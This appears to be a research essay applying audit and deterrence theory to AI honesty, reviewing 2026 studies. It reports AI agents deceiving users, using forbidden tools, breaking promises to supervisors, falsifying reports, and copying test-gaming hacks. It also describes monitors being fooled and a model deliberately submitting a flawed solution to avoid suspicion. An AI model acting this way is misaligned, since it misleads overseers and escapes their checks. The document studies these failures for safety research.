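Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, gave two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a similar problem. One played a trader who proposed a deal, and the other played a risk manager who approved or rejected it. Only the trader knew whether the deal hedged a risk or speculated. It could attach four fixed-format claims about its intent, two risk limits and its confidence. The manager audited the deal with probability q by comparing some or all of these claims with the facts. The trader gained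 V points from an approved deal and lost L if an audit exposed a breach. Each setting had 200 deals, repeated with five random seeds.

When the trader attached claims, the manager approved over 96% of the borderline deals, all of which complied with the limits. Without claims, the manager approved about 9% when it did no audits and none when it audited every deal. The protocol has the manager reject unclear deals that come without claims, so this gap is weak evidence about incentives.

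The test of deterrence varied the stakes while holding the audit rate at 30%. For a gain V and a penalty L, the deterrence condition requires a detection chance of at least V/(V + L), ignoring the small cost of writing the claims.

| Gain from approval (V) | Penalty (L) | Detection chance needed | Highest possible detection chance | Approved deals that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 30% | 0.0% |
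| 1 | 2 | 33% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 30% | 0.4% |

A payoff-seeking trader would lie in the last two rows, yet hardly any bad deals got through. The figure also stayed below 1% in the main experiment when there were no audits. It is low partly because the experiment was designed so that about half the deals complied. Even so, GPT-4.1 seems to have been mostly honest for reasons unrelated to the audits, much as a dislike of lying changed people's behavior in the laboratory test of evidence games.

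Bańka and Chudziak also conclude that checking one claim at random is about as safe as checking all four, because bad approvals were 0.6% in one case and 1.0% in the other. But the single checks never found a bad claim, whereas 26% of full audits did. If 26% of deals contain at least one bad claim out of four, a random single check should find one at least 6.5% of the time. A weaker audit should not make the trader more honest, so the single checks were probably missing bad claims. The experiment also used one model with fixed prompts and assumed that audits make no mistakes.

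Models may depart from the theory because they are bad at calculating payoffs. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested followed the incentives closely when a menu listed the payoffs, but much less closely when they had to work them out. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a model playing an online merchant was instructed to exploit a penalty rule that allows a low rate of complaints. A perfect calculator would lie as often as it could without being penalized. The model lied more often than that, with a fabrication rate of 47% to 77%, and its reputation collapsed. This is little comfort for an overseer, because the model did its customers far more harm than a perfect calculator would have done.

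### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues build the rule into training, so the model doesn't need to calculate anything. A *solver* gets a programming problem and either writes a program or abstains. An *auditor* reads the program and either abstains or writes one test that should fail if the program has a bug. Both start as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model.

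In each of 80 training rounds, the solver trains for 75 steps and then the auditor does the same. A controller then scores the pair by the overseer's own values: 1 for a correct program that the auditor does not flag, 0.5 for a bug it catches, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed bug. Before the next round, the controller picks one of eight reward tables, favouring those that have recently done well but still trying the others.

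Agarwal and colleagues call every wrong program a "hallucination", whether or not the auditor catches it.

| Training | Wrong programs, as a share of held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default table | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The last figure is 52% below the best of the fixed alternatives, but two of those alternatives were weak comparisons. When the solver trained alone, and when rewards were always 0 or 1, a wrong program scored 0, the same as abstaining, so guessing carried no penalty.

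The default table is a fairer comparison, since it takes 1 point from the solver for a bug that the auditor catches. But the auditor almost stopped looking for bugs. In a test after 46 rounds, it abstained 99.7% of the time. An uncaught bug earned the solver 0.1 points, the same as abstaining, so guessing again carried almost no risk of a penalty.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the auditor having less to gain from checking as the solver improves, which is similar to the reasoning in the inspection game. This explanation is incomplete, because about 60% of the held-out tasks still ended in a wrong program. The auditor also lost 2 points for an invalid test and gained only 1 for a real catch, which may have discouraged a small model from trying.

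It isn't clear why changing the rewards worked so much better. By the end, the controller rated all eight tables within 0.02 points of one another, so it had not found one that was clearly better. The changes themselves may have kept both models from settling into poor strategies. A run that switched tables at random would help test this explanation, and so would repeated runs, since each method had only one.

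On a second benchmark, 400 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards wrote wrong programs for 57% of tasks, compared with 84% under the fixed rewards of 0 or 1. Agarwal and colleagues report this as a 32% relative reduction. But the solver also abstained much more often and solved fewer problems overall, and by the overseer's own values it did worse than the untrained model. It did abstain on the right problems, since 99% of its programs were wrong when the researchers forced it to answer them.

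Abstaining is also the easiest way to cut errors. In a separate run, Agarwal and colleagues trained the solver alone and rewarded it with 0.1 points for abstaining. It then abstained on 97.5% of the held-out tasks and on all 400 tasks of the second benchmark. Its wrong programs fell to 1% and zero, respectively, far below the main result. An engineer who counted only false claims would have picked this model as the most honest, even though it solved almost nothing.

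A payoff-maximiser would not collapse in this way. When the researchers made the solver from the main experiment answer every held-out task, it got 42% right. A solver that good would earn 0.42 points per task by always trying, about four times as much as by abstaining. The collapse probably happened because Agarwal and colleagues trained the solver with group relative policy optimisation. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, the one answer that abstains scores best in its group. Training can then make the solver abstain on problems it could have solved. The deterrence condition describes the best choice under a given rule, but training doesn't always produce a model that makes that choice.

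### When the monitor learns too

Wrong programs may be honest mistakes, but *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviour that looks more like lying. An evaluator who sees only the final result rewards the agent. A monitor reads the whole transcript and either clears the agent or accuses it, quoting evidence. A third model, the verifier, judges the accusation, and its verdict sets the monitor's reward and the agent's penalty. The agent and the monitor learn, while the verifier stays fixed.

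Li and colleagues used three kinds of task. In the role-play, the agent has a hidden aim or has made a mistake, and a user asks about it. In the search task, a forbidden tool reveals the right answers. In the shopping task, two restricted tools offer shortcuts. The researchers first trained agents for success alone, and these agents used the forbidden search tool almost every time. The researchers then tried to correct this behavior. The table gives results for the largest agent, Qwen3-8B.

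| Training | Deceptive answers in role-play | Use of the forbidden search tool | Correct search answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| For success alone | 31% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 80% | 37% | 35% |
| Fixed monitor that writes accusations | 97% | 25% | 38% |
| Monitor that learns | 7% | 0% | 47% |

Averaged over three small models, the learning monitor beat the best alternative by 26 percentage points in role-play, 15 points in successful searches without the forbidden tool, and 40 points in successful purchases without the restricted tools. The two smaller models account for much of these averages. For Qwen3-8B, the largest, the advantages were about 11, 10 and 5 points, so it is uncertain how much advantage the monitor would have with a far more capable agent.

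When the monitor was fixed, deception fell at first, then rose sharply once the agent had found wording that the monitor accepted. The small models that learned to exploit flawed arithmetic checkers followed the same pattern. A monitor that keeps learning can stop d from collapsing, even if it is less capable than the agent. On Qwen3-8B, a monitor with 3 billion parameters worked about as well as one with 8 billion.

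The verifier can also make mistakes. In the model, a correct accusation earns the monitor c points and a false one loses it c, so a verifier that is wrong in a share e of cases shifts the average score by 2·e·c. Li and colleagues prove that accuracy is still the monitor's best choice if this shift is less than c/2, that is, if the error rate is below one in four. The agent's penalty must also outweigh what it gains by deceiving. In practice, the method also needed a simple text search to confirm that the monitor's quotations appear in the transcript. Without it, the verifier upheld about half of the accusations it should have rejected, and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool nearly every time.

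### Does training create an agent that wants a high score?

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever its grader rewards behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two models apart. The paper defines a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

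Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leaders want honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. If this information had been in the prompt instead, a capable model might not have believed it, or might have recognised a test and done what it thought the tester wanted.

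They applied the method to several training stages of a version of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
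|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model also responded more strongly than the early one when the task was to falsify a report. A third test used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, models from later stages favored the grader more over both users and the company's leaders, while the balance between users and leaders changed much less.

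Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Beliefs about the grader shifted a choice of coding style by 86 percentage points on average in a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to tamper with its tests, up from 33 in the original model. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Still, of the models in these experiments, the late model is closest to the agent economists assume. That is partly good news for the engineer, because the model kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty was in its interest. But its honesty depended on that belief. If such a model is penalized in training, it may learn what the grader punishes and still lie wherever it thinks the grader won't check.

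### Agents that copy a cheat after seeing it fail

A payoff-seeking agent that sees another agent caught and punished should raise its estimate of p and cheat less. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found nearly the opposite in teams of AI agents.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program fails. Its instructions were not to tailor its code to the tests, and to report any task it couldn't complete as specified. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

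In teams, the agents could read a record of their colleagues' code. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of them cheated, compared with 94% when it contained a cheat that the system had accepted. In a later experiment, Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. This reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats cheated anyway.

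Agents may treat the record as permission to cheat, since they often cited the earlier acceptance when they explained their choice. The record also shows them how to cheat, because it contains working code that passes a test no honest program can pass. Seeing the code alone had a modest effect. When Vaid showed lone agents the same kind of code without saying where it came from, cheating rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

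These agents had no points at stake, so the experiment doesn't test whether a known penalty would deter them. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most cases. The result doesn't hold for every model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

The experiment complicates the advice that engineers should publish the results of checks, because agents learn how to cheat from a record that includes the offending code. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread. Warnings helped most when they came early. When an honest agent used the team's chat to point out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one that the system had already accepted.

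### Models that know they may be checked

Training against checks can change how small models behave. But Agarwal and colleagues ran reference tests on every program during training, and Li and colleagues' monitor read every transcript, so neither experiment shows what happens when an overseer can check only one claim in ten. Bańka and Chudziak did use random audits, but their trader was about equally honest whatever the audit rate. None of these experiments confirms the theory's central prediction, that honesty becomes the better strategy, and therefore common, once the audit rate p exceeds g/(g + F).

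A capable model that expects checks can also make its cheating harder to detect, which the basic condition leaves out. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the right answers, then deliberately handed in a flawed solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The prospect of a check led the model to lower d rather than stop cheating.

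The engineer also cannot rely on the model's written reasoning to find out whether it is taking checks into account. In about 5% of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of being graded, though neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

The method of Højmark and colleagues could test deterrence more directly. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that its overseer checks half of all claims and another to believe that the overseer checks one in a thousand, then compare how often each copy lies. The Danish letters similarly changed what taxpayers believed about audits. The test would work only if the model accepts the new belief without noticing that researchers planted it, and Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether more capable models will still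 do so.
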